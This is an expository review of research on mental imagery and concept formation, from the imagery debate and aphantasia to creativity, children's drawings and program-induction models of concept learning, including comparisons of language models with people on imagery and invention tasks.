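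Peterson, Kihlstrom and colleagues (1992), in *Mental images can be ambiguous*, found support for the distinction between the two kinds of change. People often gave the parts of an image new meanings in all conditions. They could also reverse figures that required a new front or top, particularly with a hint. A strong hint can make a large difference. Brandimonte and Gerbino (1993), in *Mental image reversal and verbal recoding*, describe an experiment in which 11 of 20 people reversed the duck/rabbit after learning that the back of the head they saw was the front of a different animal's head. That hint reveals so much that some people may have worked out the answer by reasoning.

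Brandimonte and Gerbino's own method gave people fewer hints. They had people repeat "la-la" while looking at the duck/rabbit, which makes it hard to name the animal silently. These people reversed their mental images more often than people who had stayed quiet, even without instructions to change the front or top. Putting a picture into words thus seems to help tie its image to one interpretation.

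People can also find a new figure by turning a mental image upside down. *New Percepts via Mental Imagery?* (Mast, Tartaglia and Herzog, 2012) reports that about half of the participants in an earlier experiment did this with a picture that shows a young woman one way up and an old woman the other. Those participants could see fragments of the picture as an aid. Later experimenters removed the aid and explained reversible figures only after people had memorised the test pictures. Of the 36 people who hadn't already noticed a second figure, 11 found one by turning their mental image. People can therefore sometimes reinterpret a mental image, although no one did in the first duck/rabbit experiments. They still do much better with a drawing.

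### Pictures or descriptions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery*, "mental image" can mean the experience of seeming to see something, a picture-like representation in the mind or brain that causes this experience, or whatever representation causes it, picture-like or not. Almost everyone now accepts that people have the experience. The long dispute that psychologists call the imagery debate is about its cause.

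The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn is the leading defender of the view that mental images are like pictures. *On the Ontological Status of Visual Mental Images*, an early statement of his view, compares mental imagery to a cathode ray tube, the screen in old televisions. Zenon Pylyshyn, Fodor's ally in the argument for a language of thought, became the leading critic. His *Mental imagery* (2002) defends what he calls the null hypothesis, that people reason about imagined scenes with the same kind of representation they use for everything else. Only the subject matter differs, because they are thinking about how things look. He offers this as a challenge to picture theorists and admits that he doesn't believe, "in my heart of hearts", that imagery is the same as other reasoning.

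Pylyshyn argues that recognizing the umbrella requires only a simple inference. Suppose a person represents the turned D as a curved top with a flat edge below, and the J as a vertical stroke with a hook at the bottom. Joining them gives a curved top with a central stroke that ends in a hook. Anyone who knows that umbrellas fit this description can recognize one without inspecting an inner picture.

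Finke and colleagues had already answered a related objection. Nothing in the meaning of the letter J, such as its sound or its place in the alphabet, implies that it would make a good umbrella handle, so people must have kept information about its shape. Finke and colleagues compared two machines that look at a checkerboard through a camera and report whether the pieces form an X. One stores only its answer, while the other also stores the pattern of light and dark, so only the second can later check whether the pieces also formed a tilted plus sign. The umbrella experiment shows that people, like the second machine, also store the pattern, at least for simple shapes.

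This answer refutes the idea that images consist only of labels such as "D" and "J", but not Pylyshyn's view. His descriptions can include curves, angles and positions, and a sufficiently detailed description would support the same discoveries as a picture. The students' failures when they had built the wrong figure aren't evidence against his view either, because a wrong description would also lead to a wrong answer.

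Pylyshyn therefore looks for effects that are peculiar to vision. If we draw two parallelograms, one above the other, and connect their matching corners, we see a cube that flips in depth. According to Pylyshyn, this does not happen when we only imagine the lines. He also cites the philosopher Peter Slezak, who asked people to memorise unfamiliar shapes and imagine turning them by 90 degrees. None recognised the results, though they did when they turned their own drawings. Pylyshyn regards this as the clearest evidence against the idea that vision reinterprets mental images. But the Texas experiment suggests another explanation, because its participants also failed when told to rotate the shape, and nearly half succeeded when told to reassign its top.

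Defenders of the view that mental images are like pictures point to effects of distance. Mast and colleagues describe an experiment in which people memorised a map of an island and later moved their attention from one imagined landmark to another. They took longer when the landmarks were farther apart. Pylyshyn replies that people know it takes longer to look across a greater distance, and imitate this when asked to imagine doing it. In a different test, people saw some dots, which then disappeared, and judged whether an arrow pointed to where one of them had been. They also took longer when the arrow was farther from the dot's location. Imitation is a less natural explanation here, because the task asked only for a judgement about direction.

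Practice with imagined lines can improve perception of real ones. In another experiment by Mast's co-authors, nine people looked at two vertical lines and imagined a third between them, slightly to the left or right of the middle. After thousands of trials, they got better at seeing small offsets in real lines. Six people who saw the same lines and heard the same tones without imagining anything did not improve. The samples are small, but it is hard to see how people could imitate an improvement in what they can detect. The result suggests that imagery uses some of the same machinery as vision. Pylyshyn could accept this and still deny that mental images are pictures, since he thinks that vision itself may produce descriptions.

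### People who report no images

Between 1% and 4% of people say they have no conscious mental imagery, a condition called aphantasia. *Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025) reviews research in which people with aphantasia did almost as well as others on imagery tasks. If tasks like the umbrella required inner pictures and these people had none, we would expect them to fail.

McCarty and Morales also gave an expanded version of the umbrella task to 100 people, who filled in a questionnaire about how vivid their mental images were. The correlation between vividness and success was −0.17, too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. The only person with the lowest possible vividness score, which indicates aphantasia, came fifth, whereas four of the seven people with the most vivid imagery came 77th or lower. One person with aphantasia proves little, but the results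 as a whole don't suggest that vivid images help.

People with aphantasia often report that they solve such problems in words, which fits Pylyshyn's view. But people's reports about their own strategies are unreliable. Some researchers suggest that people with aphantasia have images without being conscious of them. In the encyclopedia's terms, they would lack the experience but still have the representation that usually causes it.

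Another possibility is that imagining how an object looks and imagining where things are depend on different abilities. Brain damage can remove conscious imagery while leaving spatial reasoning intact, and people with aphantasia do worse than others at remembering the objects in a scene but not at remembering its layout. The umbrella task depends on where the curve, the stem and the hook go, not on their colour. Someone could therefore keep a map of where the parts go without picturing a faint copy of an umbrella. That would be enough to carry out Hume's operations, but it would fit poorly with his account of what ideas are like.

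### Language models and the umbrella task

McCarty and Morales gave the same task to language models, using 48 new sets of instructions and 12 adapted from the 1989 experiments. The models received the instructions as text. Each human participant heard recordings of 15 of the 60 sets and was not allowed to draw. Other people rated how well each answer fitted a picture of the figure, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). McCarty and Morales also rated the answers, and their ratings counted for half of the final score.

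| Who did the task | Average score |
|---|---|
| People | 2.85 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2.04 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 2.53 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 2.97 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 3.35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 3.65 |
| o3, high reasoning | 3.13 |
| o3, high reasoning, with generated images | 2.77 |

GPT-5 and o3 are OpenAI models from 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro is a Google model from November of that year. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro clearly beat the human average when they reasoned at length. They probably had not simply memorised the answers, since most of the figures were new and no model solved all of the old ones.

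"Reasoning" here means text that a model writes before it answers. The model can use this text like scratch paper, noting where each part goes and referring back to it, while the people had to keep everything in their heads. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 did much worse than the people, so its higher score with long reasoning is not good evidence that it has a better imagination.

The results strengthen Pylyshyn's point that success on this task needn't involve an inner picture. McCarty and Morales conclude that language alone may be sufficient. But people may solve the task differently, and the models may not rely on language alone. Some learned from images as well as text, and even models trained only on text can form internal representations that match a spatial layout. Comparing two versions of the model Qwen 3 could in principle separate the effects of text and images. The version trained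 without images scored 1.58 and the version trained with them scored 1.99, but this difference was not statistically reliable, and both scores were low.

McCarty and Morales also had models work with actual pictures. At each step, the model had to generate an image or modify the previous one, then use the result to answer. o3 did worse this way, perhaps because image generators often make mistakes when they combine parts, which would have left it working from faulty sketches. Two weaker models showed no reliable difference. Accurate sketches did help the students in 1989. On 18 trials in the second experiment, they had built the right figure in imagination without naming the intended object, and on 15 of those they named it as soon as they looked at their own drawing.

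## What people produce when asked to invent something

In the umbrella experiments, the instructions usually told people which parts to use and where to put them. Inventors have to choose for themselves, and most choose conservatively. In 1994, the psychologist Thomas Ward published experiments in which people drew animals from another planet. Most of the animals had eyes, legs and bilateral symmetry (a left half that mirrors the right), even when Ward asked people to use their wildest imagination. Science fiction writers showed the same tendency, which Ward called structured imagination. Birdsell's *Creative Cognition* later reported the same result from a similar task.

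The recombination view predicts that imaginary animals will have familiar parts, such as eyes and legs, but it doesn't by itself predict that they will be symmetrical. On Hume's account, the imagination could put three legs on one side of an animal and none on the other, yet people rarely draw such a thing. They must be using knowledge of how the parts usually go together.

Ward proposed that people usually think of a particular known example, such as a dog, and alter it. Because this takes effort, they tend to settle for whichever example comes to mind first. Ward's group later tested this by asking 30 students to list the first 20 animals they could think of. Another 71 students drew alien animals and then wrote down what had influenced them. Forty-five of them named at least one particular animal from Earth. The animals that the first group listed more often and earlier tended to inspire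 more aliens (a correlation of 0.53). Ratings of how typical each animal was did not predict its influence. Humans were an exception, as only one student in the first group listed them but 12 in the second based an alien on them.

The group also asked students to invent tools for an intelligent species without limbs. These students relied on familiar tools about as often as students who had no such restriction, but they changed the features that require limbs. Only 23% gave their tool a handle, compared with 73% of the others, and 39% gave it a mouthpiece, compared with 1%. When students invented fruit, telling them not to feel bound by fruit on Earth only reduced the share who relied on known examples from 66% to 48%.

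Copying a single animal may not explain every drawing, though. Students who named no particular animal drew aliens that judges rated as more original, but these aliens had sense organs, limbs and symmetry about as often as the rest. Perhaps these students copied an animal without noticing, or perhaps they relied on general knowledge of what animals are like.

### Houses with wings

Children's drawings show which alterations come easily. Karmiloff-Smith (1990), in *Constraints on representational change*, asked 54 children aged 4 to 11 to draw a house and then a house that doesn't exist, and to do the same for a man and an animal. The children's changes depended on their age, and most of the changes correspond to Hume's operations.

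| Change to the usual drawing | Example | Operation | Age group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a part out | A house without windows or a door | Splitting | 4–6 |
| Altering size or shape | A house with oval windows | Deforming | 4–6 |
| Moving or turning a part | A house with its door in the roof | Joining | 8–10 |
| Adding a part from another category | A house with wings | Joining | 8–10 |

Karmiloff-Smith attributed the late arrival of joining to how children learn to draw. A young child knows how to draw a house as a fixed list of steps, perhaps walls, then roof, chimney, windows and door. The child can't easily interrupt the list or borrow a step from the list for drawing a bird. Later the child reorganises this knowledge into separate features that can go in any order. If this is right, children can't at first recombine the parts of a familiar drawing, even though they draw each part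 every time.

Later experiments weakened this explanation. Five-year-olds can draw a house with wings if someone asks for exactly that, but children are older before they think of doing so when asked only for a house that doesn't exist. Five-year-olds can also stop partway through a drawing to add something new. Researchers disagreed about how fixed the order of steps is. Spensley and Taylor (1999), in *The Development of Cognitive Flexibility*, recorded every element and found little rigidity. Barlow, Jolley and colleagues (2003), in *Rigidity in children's drawings and its relation with representational change*, found that children kept to a fairly constant order, but that this did not predict how well they could alter their drawings.

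Zhi, Thomas and Robinson (1997), in *Constraints on Representational Change*, asked preschool children to draw a man with two heads, which requires inserting an extra part from the same category. Most children kept to their usual drawing order, whether or not they succeeded. Those who failed tended to draw two complete men, as if they had to finish the routine once they had started it. Those who succeeded added the second head early.

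In *Relationships Between Procedural Rigidity and Interrepresentational Change in Children's Drawing Behavior*, Picard and Vinter (2007) therefore measured two kinds of rigidity separately. They had 240 children aged 5, 7 and 9 draw a house with wings, a mushroom with arms, a house turned into a boot and a mushroom turned into a castle. A quarter of the children drew from imagination, and the others copied clay models, photographs or line drawings. The researchers scored from 0 to 4 how fully each child merged the two things. Wings attached as separate closed shapes earned 1 or 2 points, and a single outline around both things earned 3 or 4.

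The two rigidity scores, each from 0 to 1, measured how far the child kept the usual order of parts and how much of the usual drawing the child finished before adding anything foreign. For example, one child drew the walls of a house, then two wings, then the roof, chimney, windows and door in the normal order. This child scored 1 for order but 0.14 for finishing the routine, because only one of the seven usual parts came before the wings.

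| What the children worked from | Merging (0–4) | Usual order kept (0–1) | Routine finished first (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagination | 1.95 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Clay models | 3.10 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Photographs | 3.14 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Line drawings | 3.82 | 0.68 | 0.26 |

Among the children who drew from imagination, the older ones merged the objects more fully and interrupted their routine sooner, but they kept to the usual order just as much as the younger ones. Picard and Vinter concluded that difficulty in interrupting a routine early may hold children back, but that a fixed order does not. Early interruption isn't enough by itself, since five-year-olds with a clay model interrupted their routine about as early as nine-year-olds but still merged the objects less well.

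The surviving part of the explanation is also open to doubt. A child who wants to draw one outline around a house and a boot has to draw the boot near the beginning, while a child who wants to add wings can leave them until the end. Early interruption may therefore result from planning a merged object, rather than make that planning possible.

### Copying an example or sampling parts

A child asked to draw a strange house starts from the usual drawing, but an adult inventing an animal might start from knowledge of the whole category. *A probabilistic account of exemplar and category generation* (Jern and Kemp, 2013) suggests that people learn how often various features occur in a category and then sample from this distribution, picking features at random in proportion to how common they are. To invent a salad, for example, someone might pick the leaves, the vegetable and the protein separately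 in this way, and get rocket with squash and tofu.

Sampling and copying often produce the same results. Suppose a category consists of lines of different lengths. Over many attempts, someone who recalls one of the lines each time and changes its length slightly will produce the same spread of lengths as someone who samples from a distribution with a peak at each remembered line. To distinguish sampling from copying, Jern and Kemp needed a category whose members have distinct parts.

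Thirty students saw cards with four letters arranged in a circle and were told that each card was the genome of a flu strain. The letters came in pairs. In one version, the top and bottom letters were one of four pairs, and the left and right letters were one of four other pairs. The students saw eight of the 16 possible combinations, then guessed three more strains that were likely to exist. A student who copied a card and changed one letter would break up a pair, whereas a student who sampled whole pairs would often produce one of the eight missing combinations.

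The missing combinations made up 57% of the guesses, although the 16 letters can fill four positions in about 65,000 ways. No other guess occurred more than twice. Some students used tablets that recorded the order in which they wrote the letters. In 77% of their guesses, they completed one pair before starting the other, compared with 33% expected by chance. They also tended to pause between the pairs. In a second experiment, some pairs appeared on more cards than others, and the most common guess combined the two most common pairs, so students had also learned how common the pairs were.

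Jern and Kemp rule out copying a card and changing one letter at a time. They admit that copying a card and swapping a whole pair could produce the same guesses, and they regard this as a version of their own theory. So the experiment doesn't settle whether people start from a single example. It is still good evidence of recombination, since the students found the parts for themselves and put them into new arrangements. But the guesses would be the same whether the parts were stored as Hume's images or as Fodor's word-like symbols.

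Sampling each part separately also works only if the parts vary independently, as the pairs of letters did. In animals, feathers usually come with wings, and the legs on the left match those on the right. If people chose each leg separately, lopsided aliens would be common. Jern and Kemp accept that categories with such connections need a different sampling mechanism. Copying an animal preserves its symmetry, which is a reason to think Ward's students did at least some copying.

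### Inventing without a familiar category

People may also copy familiar animals because the instructions ask for an animal. In an experiment Ward and Cynthia Sifonis published in 1997, some people were asked to invent an alien animal, others an animal wildly different from those on Earth, and others a living thing. Those asked for a living thing produced the most diverse inventions, many of which lacked the standard features of animals, so the wording of the instructions explains some of the conformity.

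Dennis and Little (2017), in *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation*, tried to remove such cues by using abstract coloured blobs. On each of 27 trials, 113 students saw four blobs that supposedly belonged to one category and used a mouse to draw another member. One group saw four similar blobs. The other two groups saw three similar blobs and an odd one, and one of these groups also had to explain their thinking before and while they drew. Two raters judged whether each drawing copied one of the blobs, averaged them or showed some imagination.

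All three groups mostly copied. Even without a familiar category to draw on, people relied on the examples in front of them. This supports Ward's idea that people start from whatever is most available, but it is weak evidence about the limits of imagination. A near-copy is a sensible answer to a request for another member of a category, and nothing in the task rewarded originality. Jern and Kemp's students, by contrast, had to guess strains that weren't on the cards.

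The students who explained their thinking copied less and produced more drawings that went beyond the blobs. Some drew a spaceship, reasoning that alien shapes would need one. Seeing an odd blob made no reliable difference on its own. Because everyone who gave explanations had also seen an odd blob, the experiment can't show whether explaining would help without it.

### Borrowing from a pickle

If people invent by altering the first example that comes to mind, a different starting point should change what they invent. The Swiss engineer George de Mestral, for example, got the idea for Velcro in 1941 from the hooked burrs that stuck to his dog's fur. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden counts such unfamiliar pairings of familiar ideas as one of several kinds of creativity.

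In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) tested whether random pairings help creativity. They asked 140 people to invent new features for ten everyday products, such as a backpack, a car and a desk. Half of the ideas had to borrow a property from a randomly chosen source, such as an octopus, a cactus or a pickle. The other half had to meet a user need that existing products don't satisfy. Seven language models from 2024 and 2025 did the same tasks. One of the models, o3, rewrote all 2,800 ideas as short product descriptions to hide differences in style. About 1,000 people then rated ideas from 1 to 5.

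Borrowing from a random source raised the average originality of people's ideas from 2.57 to 2.93. Some of this gain may come from the comparison condition, because thinking about users' needs could steer people towards practical ideas. The models' ideas were more original than people's on average, and borrowing didn't reliably change their originality overall. For both people and models, sources more remote from the product led to more original ideas. In the more distant half of the pairings, borrowing also increased the originality of ideas from the two best models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may already draw on many domains without being told to, but they didn't examine how the models arrived at their ideas.

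People and models also borrowed different things. Asked for a car inspired by a pickle, many people proposed bumpy green paint, while a model proposed tiny capsules of brine that would seal scratches. Given a cactus, people proposed a backpack with thorns to deter thieves, and a model proposed one that collects water from the air. The first author scored all 1,400 borrowed ideas from 1, for borrowing only an appearance, to 5, for borrowing only a mechanism or a principle of organisation. People's ideas clustered near the bottom and the models' near the top. A single scorer who knew the hypothesis could have been biased, but the examples above show the same difference.

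Green paint is a simple case of Hume's operations, in which someone separates the colour from the pickle and joins it to the car. The capsules require more, because the inventor has to notice that brine protects a cucumber from decay, find something in a car that also needs protection, and give the brine a corresponding job. Hume's operations include moving the brine, but they don't explain how anyone finds the correspondence. Finding it also seems to make inventions more useful, since people's ideas were rated more useful when they borrowed more of a mechanism. The most original tenth of people's borrowed ideas matched the models' top tenth in originality but scored 0.81 points lower for usefulness. One of the people's ideas in that group was a green desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed.

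Liu and colleagues suggest that people think of a pickle's colour and bumps first because they have seen and held pickles far more often than they have read about fermentation. The models learned about pickles mainly from text, which may describe how pickling works more fully than it describes how pickles look. This explanation fits concept empiricism, but it would also fit a theory in which people store word-like facts and recall the most familiar ones first. Liu and colleagues also gave several models different instructions. Models told to answer like a lazy person wrote less but still mostly borrowed mechanisms, while those told to answer like an artist who notices how things look proposed pickle-green cars too.

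## Learning a new concept by combining simpler ones

Someone who learns a concept from examples has to work out what its parts are, unlike someone who invents a car inspired by a pickle, who already knows which two things to combine. For example, a child who hears adults call only some men "uncle" must discover that the word means, roughly, a parent's brother, although nobody has pointed out that parents and brothers matter. One account of how people do this is program induction, in which a learner searches for a short rule or procedure that explains the examples.

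### Short rules and long ones

How far a learner should trust a rule depends on how well it fits the examples and on how plausible it was beforehand. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(h | examples) ∝ P(examples | h) × P(h)

Here h is a candidate rule, P(h) is its probability before the learner sees any examples, and P(examples | h) is the probability of seeing those examples if the rule is true. The learner multiplies these two probabilities for each rule and rescales the results so they add up to 1. In program induction, P(h) falls as the rule gets longer.

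Suppose a red square belongs to some category, and a blue square and a blue circle do not. The rules "red" and "red and square" both fit all three examples, so P(examples | h) is 1 for each. If each feature in a rule divides its starting probability by 10, "red" starts at 0.1 and "red and square" at 0.01. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 91% for "red" and 9% for "red and square", so the learner should bet that a red circle belongs too.

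If the red circle is labeled as not belonging, the learner can still keep the short rule by treating that label as a mistake. Suppose the learner thinks 1% of labels are wrong. The score for "red" is then 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001, and the score for "red and square" is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. The longer rule's score is now about ten times higher.

*A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) derives the starting probabilities from a grammar for building rules. Building a rule takes a series of choices, such as whether to add another condition or stop, and longer rules are less probable because they require more choices. In the paper's main example, a rule that mentions one feature starts out tens of thousands of times more probable than one that mentions four. The short rule misclassifies two of nine objects, while the long one classifies them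 all correctly. One-feature rules score highest if each mistake divides a rule's score by about 2.7, but the long rule scores highest if each mistake divides it by about 400. Seeing the same objects again increases the penalty for each mistake, so the model starts with a simple rule that mostly works and moves to an exact one with practice.

Goodman and colleagues also use the model to answer an old objection to rules. An object either satisfies a rule or doesn't, yet people think that some members of a category are better examples than others. They reply that a learner is usually unsure which rule is correct, and will be most confident about objects that satisfy most of the likely rules. They report that the model matches people's judgements well in several well-known experiments.

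### Six kinds of category

In 1961, the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published a study of categories built from three features. If objects can be black or white, square or circular, and small or large, there are eight possible objects and 70 ways to put four of them in a category. Many of these categories apply the same kind of rule to different features, such as "all the black ones" and "all the large ones". Grouping those together leaves six types.

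Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed that the difficulty of learning a category depends on the length of its shortest rule, which he measured by counting every mention of a feature. The rule for Type II below, "black and square, or white and circular", has a length of four.

| Type | Example of a category | Length according to Feldman |
|---|---|---|
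| I | All the black objects | 1 |
| II | The black squares and the white circles | 4 |
| III | The black objects except the large circle, plus the large white square | 6 |
| IV | The black objects except the large circle, plus the small white square | 6 |
| V | The black objects except the large circle, plus the large white circle | 6 |
| VI | The small black square, large black circle, large white square and small white circle | 10 |

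Shepard and colleagues had found that Type I was the easiest to learn, followed by Type II, then Types III to V, which were about equally hard, and finally Type VI. Feldman's lengths give the same order.

The match is less exact than it looks, because Feldman used approximate methods to shorten the rules and missed some shorter ones. The rule for Type III needs only four mentions of features ("small and black, or large and square"), and the rule for Type IV ("at least two of black, square and small") can be written out with five. The correct lengths for Types I to VI are therefore 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10, so the theory no longer predicts that Type II is easier than Type III. This may not be a problem for the theory, because Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, describe Type II as about as hard as Types III to V.

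Feldman's own experiments covered 41 types of category with three or four features. He showed 215 people drawings of amoebas whose nuclei differed in shape, size, shading and number. The examples of a species appeared at the top of the screen and all the other amoebas below, and people then classified each amoeba from memory. They did worse as the rule got longer, and better when the smaller of the two groups was labelled as the examples. Rule length and labelling together explained about half of the variation in performance, which is a lot for such a simple theory.

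An older finding is that people learn "black and square" more easily than "black or square", although both rules mention two features. Both rules divide the four kinds of object (black or white, square or circle) into one kind and the other three. The category is the single kind (black squares) for "and", but the larger group (everything except white circles) for "or". Feldman concludes that people may find "or" harder because of this difference in labelling, and not because of anything special about the word.

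### Letters built from strokes

In 2015, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum applied program induction to handwritten characters. Their model combines simple strokes into larger parts, then relates the parts to each other, for example by starting one where another ends. *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity* explains that each character is a simple program that the model can run. Running it twice produces two slightly different drawings, just as a person writes a letter slightly differently each time. The model can also assemble its strokes into characters that no alphabet contains.

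In the main test, people and models saw one drawing of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among 20 from its alphabet. People chose the wrong character 4.5% of the time and the model 3.3%, compared with 8% for the best neural network in the study. The model had already learned from 30 other alphabets and from data on how people moved the pen. Adults also have years of practice with writing, so the comparison with people is reasonably fair.

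Zhou, Feinman and Lake later tested people and a program-induction model on invented "alien figures" made of connected parts. Both generalised from a few examples in similar ways, and both tended to accept a figure as the same kind when it was rotated or its parts were attached at different places. When people drew new figures, they sometimes did things the model did not, such as completing a set or rearranging the parts in a very unusual way.

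Strokes are about as close as these models get to Hume's materials, because people have seen and drawn them. But the program also contains an instruction for joining strokes, "start this part where that one ends," and Hume left this kind of instruction out of his account of the winged horse.

### Using a learned rule as a part

A child who understands "brother" can use it as a single part of "uncle" without working out again what a brother is. In *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023) tested whether people build concepts in stages like this. Participants watched a "magic egg" bump into a stick made of segments and change its length. In one version, the new length was the old length times the number of stripes on the egg, minus the number of spots. An egg with two stripes and one spot would turn a stick of three segments into one of five.

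Participants saw three examples, wrote down a rule and predicted what would happen in eight new cases. They then saw three more examples, with the first three still on the screen, and wrote a rule and made predictions again. One group started with eggs that had only stripes, which made the multiplication easy to find. Another group saw the same six examples with the harder three first.

By the end both groups had seen the same evidence, but the group that started with the easy examples got 45% of the predictions right and the other group got 23% (guessing would give 6%). In the first group 38% stated the correct rule, compared with 6% in the second. Of the people who had discovered the multiplication at the first stage, 79% went on to find the whole rule. Of those who began with the hard examples, 89% made complicated guesses, for instance that the stick grows if the egg has more spots than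 stripes. After seeing the easy examples, half of these people kept their guess or made it more complicated.

Zhao and colleagues explain this with a model that keeps a library of parts. The library starts with numbers, the objects' features, and the operations of addition, subtraction and multiplication. When the model finds rules that fit the first examples, it stores as many as three of them in the library, along with their pieces. It can then use "stripes times length" as a single part and needs only one subtraction to build the full rule. A model with the same initial parts but no such library did not reproduce the difference between the groups, because it tended to find the full rule with the examples in either order.

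These results complicate Hume's claim about the limits of thought. Two people with the same primitives and the same evidence can still end up with different concepts. Knowing every concept that can be built from those primitives would therefore help little in predicting which ones either person is likely to think of.

It is less clear that people reuse the first rule as a single part. They might instead find two separate effects, multiplying by stripes and subtracting spots, and simply add them together. To test this, Zhao and colleagues used examples that fitted two rules equally well:

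- stripes × length − spots
- stripes × (length − spots)

For the egg with two stripes and one spot, the first formula gives five segments and the second gives four. When people learned about stripes first, about a quarter stated the first formula and almost nobody stated the second. Reuse of "stripes × length" predicts this result, but so does adding separate effects. The researchers then taught people about spots first. Anyone who reused "length − spots" as a part should have reached the second formula, with brackets.

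Of the 126 people who learned about spots first, only five stated the formula with brackets, while about 11 stated the one without. Changing the order made the formula without brackets much less common (9%, down from 25%), so what people learned first still affected their answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people prefer to add effects together, and that some may have looked back at the examples in a different order. The experiments are strong evidence that early guesses shape later ones, but the test designed to isolate reuse mostly failed to find it.

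### Explaining the same choices without rules

*The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* notes that most theories of concept learning have relied on stored examples and avoided summaries of any kind. Such theories can explain part of the order of difficulty in the six types, including why Type I is easy and Type VI is hard. Two objects are neighbours if they differ in only one feature, so every object has three neighbours. In a Type I category, each member has two neighbours that also belong. In a Type VI category, it has none, so the objects most similar to it always have the opposite label.

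Type II is a problem for this explanation. Its members have one neighbour each in the category, while members of Types III and IV have 1.5 on average, so Type II should be harder than both. People find it easier or about equally hard. A defender of stored examples can reply that people learn to ignore size, which doesn't matter in Type II. The two black squares then look the same, as do the two white circles, and the category becomes easier. This reply is plausible, but it lets the learner separate features from objects, which brings the theory closer to one with parts.

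In the experiments with eggs and sticks, Zhao and colleagues tested a model based on similarity to the examples and several that fitted a line or curve to them. All of these predicted people's answers less well than the models with rules did. The new cases differed considerably from the examples, and similarity is of little help with such cases.

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum argues that the two approaches are both special cases of Bayesian learning. In his "number game", people see one or more numbers between 1 and 100 produced by a computer program and guess what else it might produce. If the only example is 60, many hypotheses remain possible, and averaging over them gives vague, graded answers that look like similarity judgments. If the examples are 60, 80, 10 and 30, "multiples of ten" stands out. A program that picks multiples of ten at random has a 1 in 10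 chance of producing each of these numbers, whereas a program that picks even numbers has a 1 in 50 chance. The four examples are therefore 625 times more likely under "multiples of ten" than under "even numbers", and people answer as if they had found a rule.

Lake and colleagues combined a Bayesian model with a neural network. They first drew hypotheses at random from the Bayesian model, used each to create examples, and trained the network to predict the labels of further objects. They then trained it on choices people had made in experiments. They used the number game, four of Shepard's six types, and a study by Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman in which people learned 108 invented concepts. For instance, a "wudsy" object might be the largest blue object in a group. The table shows how well each model predicted human choices it had not trained on. Scores closer to zero are better.

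| Model | Number game | Invented concepts | Shepard's types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | −31,333 | −79,023 | −5,554 |
| Network trained only on human choices | −31,465 | −106,926 | −5,925 |
| Network trained on both | −28,158 | −69,424 | −5,261 |

The combined network made the best predictions in all three, often because people prefer even simpler hypotheses than the Bayesian models predict. For example, after seeing 66 and 78 in the number game, the Bayesian model favoured multiples of 6, but many people missed this pattern, and the network gave more weight to even numbers.

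So a model can predict people's choices without storing any explicit rules. The rules may still be needed, because the network learned from examples they had generated and did much worse without those examples. But this comparison isn't decisive, because the network trained only on human choices had few to learn from. Lake and colleagues say the first stage of training may be unnecessary when there is enough human data. They say the two stages are a way to build models, not a theory of how children develop.

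### Parts that nobody has seen

The rules in this section combine "black" and "square", which we can see, with "and", "or" and "not", which we can't. Programs for drawing shapes also mix the two kinds of parts. To draw a square, a program can draw a line, turn 90 degrees and repeat these steps until it has drawn four sides. We can see the lines but not the instruction to repeat. Good evidence that people combine parts by such rules could therefore be evidence against the view that all the parts are perceptual.

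The strength of the evidence depends on whether the models need these parts. *The best game in town* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, 2023) reviews the results from the study of 108 invented concepts. Models that used only visible features or similarity to stored examples predicted people's answers poorly. Models that built everything from a single logical operation did better, and those with "and", "or", "not" and "if" built in did better still. The best models also had quantifiers such as "all" and "some".

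The weakness of the single operation "not both" is informative because it can express any rule that "and", "or" and "not" can. For example, "not black" is "not both black and black". The models therefore differed in how long their rules were, not in which of these rules they could express. Comparing rule lengths can also show that an operation is *not* a basic part. If "one or the other but not both" were as basic for people as "and", the Type VI category would have a rule with only three mentions: apply the operation to "black" and "circular", then apply it again to the result and "large". Type VI should then be easier than Type III, but it is the hardest of all the types.

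Quilty-Dunn and colleagues take such results as support for a language of thought, the inner code that Fodor proposed. They list six properties that make a kind of mental representation more like a language:

- It has separate parts, so that "pink" can drop out of "that is a pink square object" and leave the rest unchanged.
- The parts stay the same in different roles, as John does in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".
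- It applies a predicate to a subject, as in "John smokes", and the result can be true or false.
- It has logical operators such as "not" and "or".
- The mind can use it to draw conclusions automatically, without going through a spoken language.
- It can be abstract, so that a symbol for a bottle need not specify a shape or colour.

A representation can have some of these properties without the others. The argument for a language of thought is that they tend to occur together in many areas of psychology, which would be a strange coincidence if thought had no such language. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that people also think with mental images and maps.

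Some of their evidence comes from perception. People can keep track of moving objects after forgetting their colours. They can also remember that a book was open but not what colour it was, or remember a feature but assign it to the wrong object. We would expect the features to fade together if memory stored something like a photograph. So even what we see seems to end up in separable, word-like parts. This counts against Hume's claim about the format of ideas, but not his claim about their origin. *The Cross‐Linguistic Coordination of Overt Attention and Speech Production* raises the possibility that perception also supplies some of the structure, such as who did what to whom.

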